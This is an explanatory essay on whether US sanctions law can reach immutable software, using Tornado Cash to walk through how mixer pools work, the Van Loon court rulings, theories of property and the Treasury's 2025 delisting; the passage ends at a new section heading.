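# Can governments legally sanction or prohibit software that nobody can switch off?

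## How Tornado Cash worked and why nobody could switch it off

Governments mostly regulate software through the people who run it. A regulator that objects to an online service can order the company behind it to change or close it, and can fine or prosecute the company if it refuses. But some programs have no company behind them. Their developers put them on a computer network that nobody owns, then gave up every technical means of changing or stopping them. Whether a government may sanction or prohibit such a program is a new legal question, and most American court decisions on it concern the sanctions against Tornado Cash.

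Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to link. It has run on the Ethereum network since 2019. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned people under US jurisdiction from dealing with it, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody can control are not the kind of "property" that sanctions law covers. That ruling depends on a description of how the software worked and who could still change it, which is mostly accurate but gets some details wrong.

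### Accounts, keys and smart contracts

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of accounts and payments that computers around the world keep in identical copies. A person joins by installing a wallet, an application that generates an address and a private key. The address works like an account number, and anyone may see it. The private key is a long secret number that works like a password. To send money, the user signs an instruction with the key and broadcasts it to the network. A validator, one of the participants who maintain the record, checks the transaction and adds it to the chain. The sender pays a network fee for this, which users call gas, in Ethereum's own currency, Ether (ETH). No bank holds the money at any point. Nor can any single party change how Ethereum works, according to Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group whose guide to Tornado Cash is the fullest public inventory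 of its parts. (The group was no bystander: it brought its own lawsuit against the sanctions.)

The blockchain lists addresses rather than names, but its records are permanent. Nadler and Schär's *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (2023) points out that anyone who connects an address with its owner may be able to see that owner's entire transaction history, and that the tools for making such connections will keep improving. Some people have ordinary reasons to want more privacy. In the appeals court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) mentions a man who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Another began using it after somebody linked his cryptocurrency to his home address.

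Ethereum holds smart contracts as well as people's accounts. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when someone sends it a transaction. Despite the name, it need not be a legal contract. It has its own address, where it can receive money, and its code determines where that money goes. By default, a smart contract is immutable, meaning that no one, including its developers, can change, pause or remove it. Developers who want to be able to do so must write that ability into the code before publication, for instance by letting a specified address issue updates, which makes the contract mutable.

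A mutable contract can become immutable if whoever holds the power to change it transfers that power to the "zero address", a placeholder for which no private key exists. Since nobody can sign an instruction from that address, nobody can use the power again or transfer it back.

### 100 ETH through a pool

The core of Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts called pools, each of which accepts a fixed amount of one currency. There are pools for 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ETH, and others for various tokens. Suppose a user holds 100 ETH at an address that others can link to her name, and she wants to spend it without that link.

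Her computer first generates a "note", a long string of digits that she keeps secret. It then computes a hash of the note, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the note. She sends the hash and her 100 ETH to the pool, which adds the hash to a public list. Everyone can see that her address has made a deposit.

Some weeks later, she wants to withdraw the money to a new address. Coin Center explains the withdrawal by dividing the note into two halves, a "secret" and a "lock". She sends the pool a hash of the lock and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The pool's code checks that the proof comes from a note whose hash is on the public list, that the lock belongs to that note, and that nobody has submitted the lock before. If so, the pool pays 100 ETH to the new address and records the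 lock as spent, so nobody can use the note again. The proof does not reveal which entry on the list was hers.

No person takes part in any of this or holds the money between deposit and withdrawal. The code guarantees one withdrawal of the fixed amount for each deposit. Coin Center goes further and writes that users withdraw the very tokens they put in. That is imprecise, because a pool holds one common balance of interchangeable Ether.

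The cryptography hides little unless other people also use the pool. If a pool has only one user, any observer can link her deposit of 100 ETH from one address to her withdrawal of 100 ETH to another. With a thousand unspent deposits in the pool and no other clues, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from. The fixed amounts also help hide the link, because a deposit and withdrawal of an unusual amount, such as 37.2 ETH, would be easy to match.

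Other clues usually exist, though. A spokesperson for Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, said in CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) that the firm could often still follow funds through such tools. Gavin Andresen, a former Bitcoin developer, half expected researchers to find one day that 85% of Tornado Cash use had not been private, because ordinary people leak information about their wallets in other ways. The choice of pool matters too, because a user gets hardly any cover in a pool that few others use. L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, a monitoring page that described the system as it stood in October 2026, showed 8,910 deposits over the previous 30 days, of which some 8,630 were in a single currency. One of the six currencies had none.

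The withdrawal can still expose the user, because the new address needs Ether to pay the network fee, called gas, and whoever sends that Ether creates the link the user wanted to avoid. A relayer solves this problem. This is a third party who submits the withdrawal and pays the gas in return for a cut. In Willett's simplified example, the gas costs 1 ETH and the relayer charges 2, so 97 of the 100 ETH reach the new address. The relayer cannot steal those 97 ETH, because the pool's code sends them only where the user has directed. Using a relayer is optional, but US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), the ruling that the appeals court later reversed, cites a government figure that 84% of transactions used one.

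### How the developers gave up control in 2020

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev were among the developers who launched Tornado Cash in August 2019. At that stage they could still interfere with it. Most of the early pools gave one address the role of "operator". The operator could pass that role to another address and could replace the verifier, the component that checks the zero-knowledge proofs. Being able to replace the verifier amounted to control over the money, because the operator could install one that accepted false proofs. CoinDesk reported that the developers held this control through a multi-signature wallet, which requires several people to sign.

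According to Willett, the developers lost control in a 2020 "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 users took part and at least twenty smart contracts became immutable. The technical sources describe two separate events, and the ceremony did not remove anyone's control.

The ceremony made the proofs trustworthy but did not affect who could alter the contracts. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind need cryptographic keys that somebody must generate in advance. Generating them also produces a secret that would let anyone who had it forge proofs and withdraw other people's deposits. A ceremony therefore spreads the work over many participants. Each adds a random contribution and then destroys it, and as long as at least one does so honestly, nobody can reconstruct the secret. L2BEAT records 1,114 contributions over ten days, 664 of them anonymous, and lists the remaining risk that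 invalid withdrawals would become possible if all the participants colluded. Tornado Cash's own documentation cites the number of contributors as a reason why nobody can fake proofs.

The ceremony ended on 10 May 2020. Three days later The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) called it "a key step towards" a system that required no trust in its makers, which implies that at least one step remained. That step came on 18 May. According to Coin Center's reconstruction, the operator used its first power one last time to install the verifier that the ceremony had produced, then used its second to transfer the operator role to the zero address. After that, nobody could change the pools. The court's mistake is understandable, since the developers themselves conflated the two events. Storm told CoinDesk at the time that the ceremony made Tornado Cash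 "completely trustless and unstoppable".

The count of twenty pools becoming immutable in May 2020 also needs correcting. Coin Center's appendix lists twenty immutable pools, but the operator gave up its role in only twelve of them. The other eight never had an operator, so they were immutable from the start. L2BEAT dates one generation of pools to 2021, a year after the ceremony. Ten outdated pools still had an operator after the update, most of them because hardly anyone had ever used them.

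The mistake barely affects the court's conclusion, because after 18 May 2020 nobody could alter the pools that people actually used. But it does matter for understanding who gave up control. The developers, not a crowd of volunteers, ended their own power over the pools by choosing to make the key they held useless.

### What the DAO could still change

Much of the other software around the pools stayed mutable. After the pools became immutable, the developers announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose token holders vote on decisions through smart contracts. Anyone can buy its token, TORN, but holders must lock their tokens in a governance contract before they can vote, and according to Willett most have never done so.

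According to L2BEAT, a member needs 1,000 TORN to submit a proposal to a vote. Voting lasts five days, and the proposal passes if at least 100,000 TORN is cast and a simple majority is in favour. After two more days, anyone can put the decision into effect.

| Part of Tornado Cash | What it does | Who could change it after May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty immutable pools | Take deposits and pay withdrawals | Nobody |
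| Ten outdated pools | Early or barely used versions of the same | Whoever controls the operator's address |
| Official registry of pools | Tells the router, an optional gateway, which pools are current | The DAO |
| Relayer registry | Lists relayers who have put up TORN as a stake | The DAO |
| TORN token | Carries votes and rewards | The DAO, which can freeze transfers |
| Official website | Gives ordinary users a convenient way in | The DAO, which registers the current version |

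The relayer registry, one of the parts that can be changed, collects a fee on most withdrawals that go through a relayer and passes it to TORN holders who have locked their tokens. The pools charge nothing. The two Texas rulings drew opposite conclusions from this arrangement.

In May 2023, an attacker slipped a malicious proposal past the DAO's voters and took over its governance system. Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023) reported that more than $1 million disappeared before the attacker proposed to hand control back. The attacker could not reach the pools, because the DAO had no power over them. The DAO can steer users towards or away from a pool by editing its registry and website, and a malicious edit could cost careless users their deposits, but it cannot close a pool to someone who accesses it directly.

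### Four meanings of "nobody can switch it off"

People use this phrase for quite different situations, and a legal order that is futile in one of them may work in another.

In the strictest sense, software cannot be switched off when no one holds a key that controls it. Either the program has no command for pausing or changing it, or the only address that could give that command has no key. The twenty pools meet this definition. L2BEAT finds no administrator, pause function or upgrade path, and records no change to the critical contracts since 18 May 2020. As of its October 2026 figures, the pools held about $673 million and had received some 310,890 deposits.

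A program may also depend on a network that could stop it, but only if many independent participants act together. This is true of the pools too, though Willett's opinion obscures it by remarking that smart contracts "do not require validators". A withdrawal is a transaction, and it takes effect only when a validator adds it to the chain. L2BEAT notes that transactions that touched Tornado Cash were broadly censored after the listing in August 2022, mainly by block builders, the businesses that assemble transactions into batches for validators. The pools still remained available to the public. What validators could achieve if the law compelled all of them is a separate question.

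Software can also be impossible to recall because too many copies exist. Tornado Cash's source code is public, and anyone can republish it. Its website is on IPFS, a file-sharing network where a page stays available as long as at least one computer serves it. Coin Center found immutable Tornado Cash contracts on several other blockchains, including Arbitrum, Optimism and Polygon. Copying is of limited use for mixers in particular, because a new copy of a pool starts out empty and an empty pool can't hide anyone.

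Finally, an operator may exist but be unknown, out of reach or unwilling. Most earlier mixers fit this description. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* notes that users of centralised Bitcoin mixers had to trust an operator who could keep logs or cooperate with the authorities. One such service, Blender.io, took full control of its customers' money while mixing it. A government facing a business like that has the familiar problem of finding a person and making him obey. The ten outdated pools also belong in this category. The operator of one of them could only enable or disable it, and had disabled it by October 2019. The parts under the DAO come close to fitting, except that the power lies with whichever token holders vote.

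The name "Tornado Cash" covers software in all four conditions. The pools are unstoppable in the first sense, and also in the second unless the network acts jointly. They create most of the legal difficulty because they are also where the laundering happens.

### The sanctions law and the two listings of 2022

American sanctions rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the Act allows him to block "any property" in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". Blocking property means freezing it and forbidding all dealings in it without a licence. The power therefore requires property, a foreign country or national, and an interest in the property held by that country or national. The six users who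 challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions disputed all three.

Presidents apply the Act through executive orders, and two of Barack Obama's mattered here. Executive Order 13694, issued in April 2015 and widened in December 2016, deals with serious cyber attacks from abroad. Executive Order 13722, issued in March 2016, deals with North Korea and also draws on the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act. Both orders cover not only the principal offenders but also any person who "materially assisted" them or gave them technological support, goods or services. The government can therefore sanction a service for what its customers did with it.

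The orders leave the choice of targets to the Treasury, which has delegated it to its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC adds targets to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) list. This blocks all their property within US jurisdiction and generally bars US persons from dealing with them. The regulations define "person" as an individual or an entity, and "entity" to include an association, a group or any "other organization".

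OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 under the cyber order. Its reason was that the mixer did not check where its users' money came from, and that thieves relied on it for that. WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’* gives OFAC's estimate that more than $7 billion had been laundered since 2019. The district court, summarising the Treasury's press release of 8 August, wrote only of hundreds of millions. The larger figure warrants caution because a mixer's total turnover includes lawful use.

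The Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking unit already on the SDN list, stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency in March 2022. US Treasury (2022) stated that over $455 million of this went through Tornado Cash. In the part of the route that the government traced, the thieves' main address sent 2,001 ETH to a second address, which sent 2,000 ETH to the mixer in twenty of the 100 ETH deposits described above. American officials believe that such thefts help pay for North Korea's missiles and nuclear weapons. OFAC claimed only that North Korea used Tornado Cash, not that it owned or controlled the mixer.

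On 8 November 2022 OFAC withdrew this listing and issued a new one that added the North Korea order as a second legal basis and took account of further information. OFAC explained that it had sanctioned an entity called Tornado Cash, made up of its founders, its developers and the DAO, but not the individual founders, developers, DAO members or users. People could still study and discuss the open-source code, and users with money stuck in a pool could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

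OFAC's November 2022 listing of Tornado Cash included 90 distinct Ethereum addresses, although accounts of the case usually give 53 or 91. The notice announcing the listing has 91 entries, but one is a repetition (OFAC, 2022). The 53 addresses given in Willett's opinion for the November designation are only the new ones. The August listing had 38 distinct addresses, printed as 45 entries in the notice withdrawing it (OFAC, 2022). OFAC dropped one of those and added 53 (38 − 1 + 53 = 90).

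Some of the additions look careless. According to Coin Center's analysis, 26 of the 53 were empty on Ethereum. Seven of those probably referred to contracts on other blockchains, and 19 to a test network where the tokens have no value. The November list also made one important addition, the DAO's governance contract, which the August list had left out. The notices list all the addresses under a single entity's name as identifying details, much like a person's passport number. Willett's opinion describes the August listing as though OFAC had designated the website and each contract as separate entities, which is not how the notices read.

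The main dates in the courts are these:

- **August 2022:** Dutch investigators arrest Pertsev on money-laundering charges.
- **8 September 2022:** Six users of Tornado Cash file the suit that becomes *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in Texas.
- **October 2022:** Coin Center files a separate suit, *Coin Center v. Yellen*, in Florida. The district court there rules for the Treasury a year later.
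- **17 August 2023:** The district court in Texas rules for the Treasury in *Van Loon*.
- **23 August 2023:** Federal prosecutors in New York announce charges against Storm and Semenov for money laundering and sanctions violations.
- **14 May 2024:** A Dutch court convicts Pertsev of money laundering.
- **26 November 2024:** The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reverses the Texas ruling and decides for the users.
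- **21 March 2025:** The Treasury lifts the sanctions on Tornado Cash.
- **6 August 2025:** A New York jury convicts Storm on one of three counts, conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and reaches no verdict on the other two.

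## Whether code that nobody controls is property

The Coinbase exchange financially backed the six users who sued in Texas, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. They disputed all three of IEEPA's requirements: a foreign national, property and an interest in it. Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled against them on all three in 2023. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed him solely on the meaning of "property" in the 1977 statute and left the other two requirements undecided.

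### The argument in *Van Loon*

Willett's opinion for the court comes down to five steps:

1. IEEPA lets the President block only property.
2. Property means something that a person can own.
3. Owning a thing requires at least some dominion over it, and in particular the ability to exclude other people from it.
4. Nobody has any dominion over the immutable pools, and nobody can exclude anyone from them.
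5. So nobody can own the pools, they are not property, and OFAC cannot block them.

The first step comes straight from the statute. The government's case was that the pools are property, not that it could do without property.

For the second step, Willett had to find the ordinary meaning of "property", because IEEPA does not define it. He consulted dictionaries from around 1977, including an edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* whose definition covers everything that "is or may be the subject of ownership". He went back as far as Samuel Johnson's dictionary to show that the meaning had not changed. He also noted that the Treasury's own brief quoted a definition based on ownership.

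The Treasury objected to the third step, arguing that ownership "does not always mean absolute dominion". Willett agreed but replied that ownership "at least requires some dominion". He cited several Supreme Court cases, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, and the property scholar Thomas Merrill on the right to exclude, which Merrill called the "sine qua non" of property.

The fourth step is about the facts. Willett contrasted the pools with mutable contracts. Developers who wanted to comply with sanctions could disconnect a mutable contract so that nobody could use it, and in that sense somebody can own one. They cannot disconnect the pools.

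OFAC had defined property by regulation, so Pitman had not asked what the word ordinarily means. The definition is a long list that includes money, cheques, ships, patents and insurance policies, as well as "services of any nature whatsoever", "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "any other property". He asked only whether treating the pools as property was "plainly inconsistent" with this definition, and he found that it was not. The users warned that if OFAC could sanction "abstract and ownerless software code", it could forbid any intangible idea. Pitman called that argument circular because it assumed the code was ownerless, which was in dispute.

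### What *Loper Bright* changed

The two judges asked different questions partly because the Supreme Court had changed the rules between their rulings. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best.

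Pitman had deferred to OFAC even more than *Chevron* required. He followed a 1999 Fifth Circuit precedent, under which an agency applying its own regulations in a national security matter wins unless it plainly contradicts them. Willett held that this "heightened deference" was an error. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Tornado Cash Whiplash* (2025), a law firm's account of the argument among sanctions lawyers, suggests that this may have been the first time a federal court used *Loper Bright* in a national security case. Some of those lawyers were alarmed, because courts had deferred to OFAC almost completely for decades.

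OFAC's definition may survive *Loper Bright*, though. The Supreme Court left room for cases in which Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term, and IEEPA authorises "regulations prescribing definitions". In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on that clause to accept OFAC's very broad definition of "interest", in a case about a charity that raised money for Hamas. Willett acknowledged the exception in a footnote but did not decide whether it applied. He held that even if OFAC's definition counted, the pools fell outside it too.

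In *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, Levin, McDonald and colleagues present the ruling as relying on *Loper Bright*. That is true of the first half of the opinion. The second half could in principle stand without it, but only if Judge Willett's reading of OFAC's list is the only plausible one. Before *Loper Bright*, the government needed only a plausible reading, and Judge Pitman had found one.

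### Contracts, services and patents

Willett reasoned that everything on the list is something people can own. Under two standard rules of interpretation, a word takes its meaning from its neighbours, and a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those before it. He therefore read "any other property" as covering only things that can be owned. The government then had to show that the pools matched a specific item on the list, and it proposed three.

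**Contracts.** A unilateral contract is a promise that somebody accepts by doing something, such as returning a lost dog for an advertised reward. Pitman thought the pools were unilateral contracts because Tornado Cash had advertised them and published the code for people to use. The users had compared a smart contract to a vending machine because it works without human help. Pitman wrote that vending machines are examples of unilateral contracts, and that it makes no difference that a pool is automatic or immutable.

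Willett replied that every contract needs at least two parties. The operator of a mutable mixer could offer to mix people's deposits, and a user could accept by sending Ether. With an immutable pool, the user has nobody to contract with. A vending machine, by contrast, has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. Willett added that if the developers ever made an offer, they revoked it for good when they gave up control.

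The point about revocation is weak. According to the legal authority in Willett's own footnote, people normally revoke an offer by letting the other side know that they no longer mean it. The developers did almost the opposite by fixing the terms so that nobody could withdraw them.

But Pitman's conclusion doesn't follow either. The contract at a vending machine is the sale of a drink, and the machine is the equipment that carries it out. If a Tornado Cash user has a contract with somebody, the rights under it may well be property, but that would not make the program a contract. Pitman came close to saying so when he called a smart contract "a tool".

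The judges also disagreed over precedent. Pitman cited four earlier cases in which courts had described smart contracts as contracts. Willett answered that none of those cases suggested that the programs were immutable, and that the arrangements which did count as contracts had more than one party. Laws in Tennessee and Arizona prevent courts from refusing to enforce an agreement just because software carries it out, but Willett likewise read them as applying only when two people have agreed to something.

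**Services.** The government defined a service as a useful act performed for somebody else, usually for a fee. Willett found that *Black's Law Dictionary* goes on to describe a service in this sense as a commodity "in the form of human effort". The pools involve no human effort, so he concluded that they are tools for providing a service, not services themselves, and that a pool does nothing until a user sends it a deposit or a withdrawal request. He added that owning a right to a service does not mean owning whatever performs it, just as a homeowner with a right to rubbish collection does not own the collector.

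The requirement of human effort is the weakest part of the opinion. Automatic car washes and cash machines provide services with no staff present. Willett himself wrote that a pool "provides a 'service'" once a user prompts it, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires human labour. In December 2024 the government filed a brief in *Coin Center*, the parallel case from Florida, then before the Eleventh Circuit. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the government argued in its brief that a service needs no human effort, and that if OFAC could not sanction Tornado Cash, it might be unable to sanction any automated software.

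That warning goes too far, because a company provides the service at a car wash or a cash machine, and OFAC can sanction that company. Willett would have done better to say that a service needs a provider, which would have left OFAC able to sanction ordinary automated finance.

OFAC's list of kinds of property includes intangible ones such as patents and copyrights. The government argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett answered that the pools pay their creators nothing. The relayer fees come through the mutable registry, and the government had not shown that any foreigner received them. (Pitman thought the fees gave Tornado Cash an "interest" in the pools, which is a separate requirement.) Willett also noted that OFAC had not made the patent comparison in the memorandum justifying the sanctions, and an agency may not defend a decision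 in court on grounds it did not give at the time.

His main answer, however, was that patents, unlike pools, have owners. This is true, but the comparison weakens his argument in another way. An inventor cannot physically stop strangers who have seen her invention from copying it, and can exclude them only because a statute lets her sue. If a statute can make an invention ownable, then whether a thing can be owned depends on more than how it was built.

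### Unowned things and unownable things

The most questionable inference in *Van Loon* is that nobody can own the pools because nobody controls them. The law has long dealt with things that nobody controls, and it does not treat them all alike.

Wild animals are the oldest example of things that can be owned but have no owner. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court held that chasing a fox with hounds gave a man no right to it when another man killed it and carried it off. A hunter acquires a wild animal by killing it, trapping it or otherwise bringing it under his control, and until then it belongs to nobody. Abandoned goods are similar. Someone who leaves a chair on the pavement, meaning to give it up, stops owning it, and the next person who takes it home becomes its owner.

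So a thing can be ownable even if nobody controls it today. The dictionary definition that Willett quoted covers whatever "may be" owned, which includes foxes and discarded chairs. He therefore needs the stronger claim that nobody will *ever* be able to take control of the pools. The record supports that claim, at least unless the Ethereum network acts jointly to change the pools, because no key to them exists.

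A safe whose key is destroyed is a harder case for him. Suppose Anna locks her jewellery in a safe that no drill can open and melts down the only key. She can't use the jewellery, look at it or sell it in any ordinary way. Yet few lawyers would say she had stopped owning it. If somebody invented a better drill and emptied the safe, she could sue. A similar case involved the *Central America*, a steamship that sank in 1857 with a cargo of gold and lay out of reach for more than a century. When salvors recovered some of the gold, a federal appeals court held in 1992 that the insurers who had paid out on the cargo had not abandoned their claim to it.

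This case shows that the power to keep other people out is different from the right to do so, though Willett conflates them. Anna can no longer keep people out, but she still has the right to. Merrill and the Supreme Court cases that Willett cited refer to a right to exclude, but his evidence about the pools shows only that nobody has the power to exclude.

Willett could make a good reply, although he does not. Anna never meant to give up her jewellery, whereas the Tornado Cash developers deliberately ended their control of the pools and invited the world to use them, so they seem to have abandoned the pools. People usually acquire an abandoned thing by taking possession of it, which nobody can do with a pool. The developers therefore have no right left, and nobody else can acquire one. This gives the same result as *Van Loon* without assuming that a person owns only what she can control.

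Congress could make programs that nobody controls into property by creating a right over them, as it did for inventions, and giving that right to anyone it chose. The owner still couldn't switch a pool off, but she could sue people who used it. No such right existed when OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, which is enough to decide the case for the users.

The court also had a narrower ground available. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and something nobody has a claim to doesn't meet that requirement, whether or not it is property. For example, a wild fox in North Korea can be owned, but OFAC could not block it merely because someone there might catch it one day.

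### The coins in the pool

Whether users own the money in a pool is a separate question from whether anyone owns the code. Three of the six users originally claimed that the sanctions unlawfully deprived them of their Ether, which was stuck in a pool. Judge Pitman dismissed the claim because they had not pursued it, so no court examined its merits. But nothing in *Van Loon* suggests that they stopped owning their money when they deposited it.

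Deposits pass Willett's own test fairly well. Someone with an unspent note for 100 ETH can withdraw that amount at any time, and people without the note can't, so she has dominion and the power to exclude. It is less clear what she owns. A bank customer has a claim against the bank, but here there is no bank to owe her anything, and no particular coins in the common balance are hers. A court might hold that she owns a share of the balance, and is unlikely to hold that several hundred million dollars of Ether belongs to nobody.

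North Korea's Lazarus Group was already on the SDN list, so the coins it deposited were blocked property when they entered the pool. IEEPA covers "transactions involving" such property as well as the property itself. OFAC could therefore forbid Americans to deal in the hackers' money without treating the code as property.

This approach could not easily reach an American who deposited her own money and withdrew it again, because OFAC would have to show that a sanctioned party had acquired an interest in her coins. Troutman Pepper Locke warned in February 2025, while Tornado Cash was still on the sanctions list, that this might happen if mixing gave Tornado Cash itself an interest in whatever passed through. That would be difficult to argue because only the user can direct where the money goes, but the Fifth Circuit expressly took no position on interests.

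### Does it matter that the sanctions did not stop the code?

Willett observed twice that the pools kept running despite the sanctions and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. He also worried that people might break the law by accident, because anyone can send them funds through Tornado Cash without their consent.

This does little to clarify what "property" means, because blocking works by forbidding people to deal with something and has never required the thing to stop working. Troutman Pepper Locke mentions Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that was still doing business more than two years after OFAC listed it. That didn't mean Garantex had no property. If Willett meant only that the pools' survival proves that nobody can exclude anyone from them, he is right, but this repeats his fourth step.

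The sanctions also had an effect in practice. J.P. Koning, who writes about money and payments, calls them "relatively effective" in Moneyness' *Tornado Cash un-OFAC'ed* (2024). He reports that use plunged in the months after the listing and that the amount of cryptocurrency in the pools fell by more than half. A ban that scares off law-abiding Americans also leaves North Korea with fewer users to hide among. Some lawyers whom Troutman Pepper Locke describes thought the sanctions were doomed from the start and the ruling merely recognised this. They were right that OFAC could not stop the code, but the sanctions could still deter people from using it.

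### Koning's assassin

Koning's main objection is that *Van Loon* rewards people for giving up control of what they build. He imagines a Russian assassin who poisons critics of Vladimir Putin, including American citizens. OFAC can sanction this man by blocking his bank accounts, his car and his shares in companies. The assassin then builds an intelligent robot, teaches it everything he knows and destroys every means of controlling it. The robot kills in the same way he did. As Koning reads the ruling, OFAC cannot protect Americans from the robot, even though it could protect them from the assassin.

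The example of a robot walking around Moscow needs some revision, because Willett's argument applies only to things that nobody can ever bring under control, and the robot is probably not one of them. It is closer to the fox than to the pool, since it has a body that the police could capture or blow up, and a person who captured it could own it.

That does little to help OFAC, however, because the assassin gave up the robot and may no longer have any interest in it. Without a foreign interest, IEEPA does not apply. Koning's problem would apply in full to a version of the robot that existed only as immutable software. It seems strange that a dangerous thing should become harder to sanction because its maker made sure nobody could stop it.

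Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" falling outside OFAC's powers, but said that it was up to Congress to update a statute written before the modern internet. Leaving this to Congress is reasonable, because a judge who stretches "property" to cover one alarming case changes what the word means for every other use of the statute, including many that have nothing to do with hackers. In the meantime, though, the ruling affects developers. Davis and Kim point out in *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* that developers who build in a way to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions. Developers who keep the ability to fix bugs or shut out thieves therefore take on a legal risk that they would avoid by giving up all control.

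### The English approach

The United Kingdom has also had to decide what kinds of digital things can be property. English law traditionally divided personal property into "things in possession", such as a bicycle, and "things in action", such as a debt, which exist only as rights that somebody can enforce in court. A bitcoin is neither, because nobody can physically hold it and it is not a claim against anyone.

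The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law in December 2025, removes this obstacle. Its one substantive section provides that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither category. The Act leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify.

In its 2023 report on digital assets, the Law Commission, the official body whose work led to the Act, suggested what courts should look for, giving particular weight to whether a thing is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's. A coin is rivalrous because if Anna spends it, Ben cannot. A Tornado Cash pool is not rivalrous, since any number of people can use its code and each of them gets more privacy when the others do.

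An English court that followed this approach would probably reach the same result as the Fifth Circuit, that the coins are property and the code is not, but for a better reason. Whether a program is rivalrous does not depend on whether somebody has destroyed a key, so a developer could not change the answer by giving up control. Because the Act is not a sanctions law, it does not settle what British authorities may freeze. British asset freezes apply to funds and economic resources that a sanctioned person owns, holds or controls, so a program that nobody owns or controls would be hard to target there too.

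### How far the ruling reaches

*Van Loon* binds the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the three states of the Fifth Circuit. Courts elsewhere need not follow it. It interprets IEEPA and the North Korea sanctions statute that borrows IEEPA's powers, and it does not restrict what Congress may authorise in future. Bracewell (2024), another law firm, thought somebody in Congress would probably try to extend OFAC's powers to immutable contracts. The ruling covers only immutable contracts, and Levin and colleagues note that OFAC may still be able to block mutable ones.

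Steven Levy, writing on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, goes further and argues that it effectively prevents the government from using IEEPA to ban Bitcoin. The argument has some force for the Bitcoin network, which no one owns. It fails for the coins, because people own them, and OFAC can block those in which a sanctioned foreigner has an interest.

The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. In March 2025 it tried to limit the decision's effect in the Texas trial court, which still had to enter a final judgment. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, the Treasury wanted a judgment that covered only the immutable contracts or, failing that, a pause while it took Tornado Cash off the list. The Treasury argued that the Fifth Circuit had not decided whether Tornado Cash was an entity or whether the mutable contracts were property, and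 that cancelling the whole listing would harm national security.

A few days later, on 21 March, the Treasury delisted Tornado Cash anyway. OFAC's notice removed the entity, the website and every listed address, including the mutable contracts that the Fifth Circuit had not protected. Roman Semenov stayed on the list under the North Korea programme. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury said "we have exercised our discretion" and avoided saying that the court had forced the delisting. On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the Texas court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was "now moot", meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

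The users objected that the government could list Tornado Cash again. Pitman, who had ruled against them in 2023, now agreed. In the passages from his order that The Rage quotes, he noted that the government had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone and might re-enact "precisely the same" designation. He also noted that the government described the delisting as discretionary and did not acknowledge that the Fifth Circuit had required it. He entered judgment for the users at the end of April 2025.

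The order, as quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, says that the November 2022 designation of Tornado Cash is unlawful, that the court sets it aside, and that the government is "permanently enjoined from enforcing it". This clearly prevents the Treasury from reviving that designation, but the order does not say that OFAC may never list a Tornado Cash entity on other grounds, or block a mutable contract under a new designation. DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* described the judgment more broadly, reporting that the government could not sanction Tornado Cash again.

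Pitman's judgment also went further than the Fifth Circuit's reasoning by setting aside the whole listing, not just the part covering the immutable pools. The appeals court had not objected to blocking the rest.

The Florida case ended without an opinion from a second appeals court, which might have disagreed with the Fifth Circuit and left the Supreme Court a conflict to resolve. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that on 3 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, at the request of both sides, vacated the Florida ruling in the Treasury's favour and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case as moot. The government had wanted the appeal decided on whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools, which depended on who or what "Tornado Cash" was. The Fifth Circuit had declined to answer either question.

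## Whether there is a person or group behind the code to sanction

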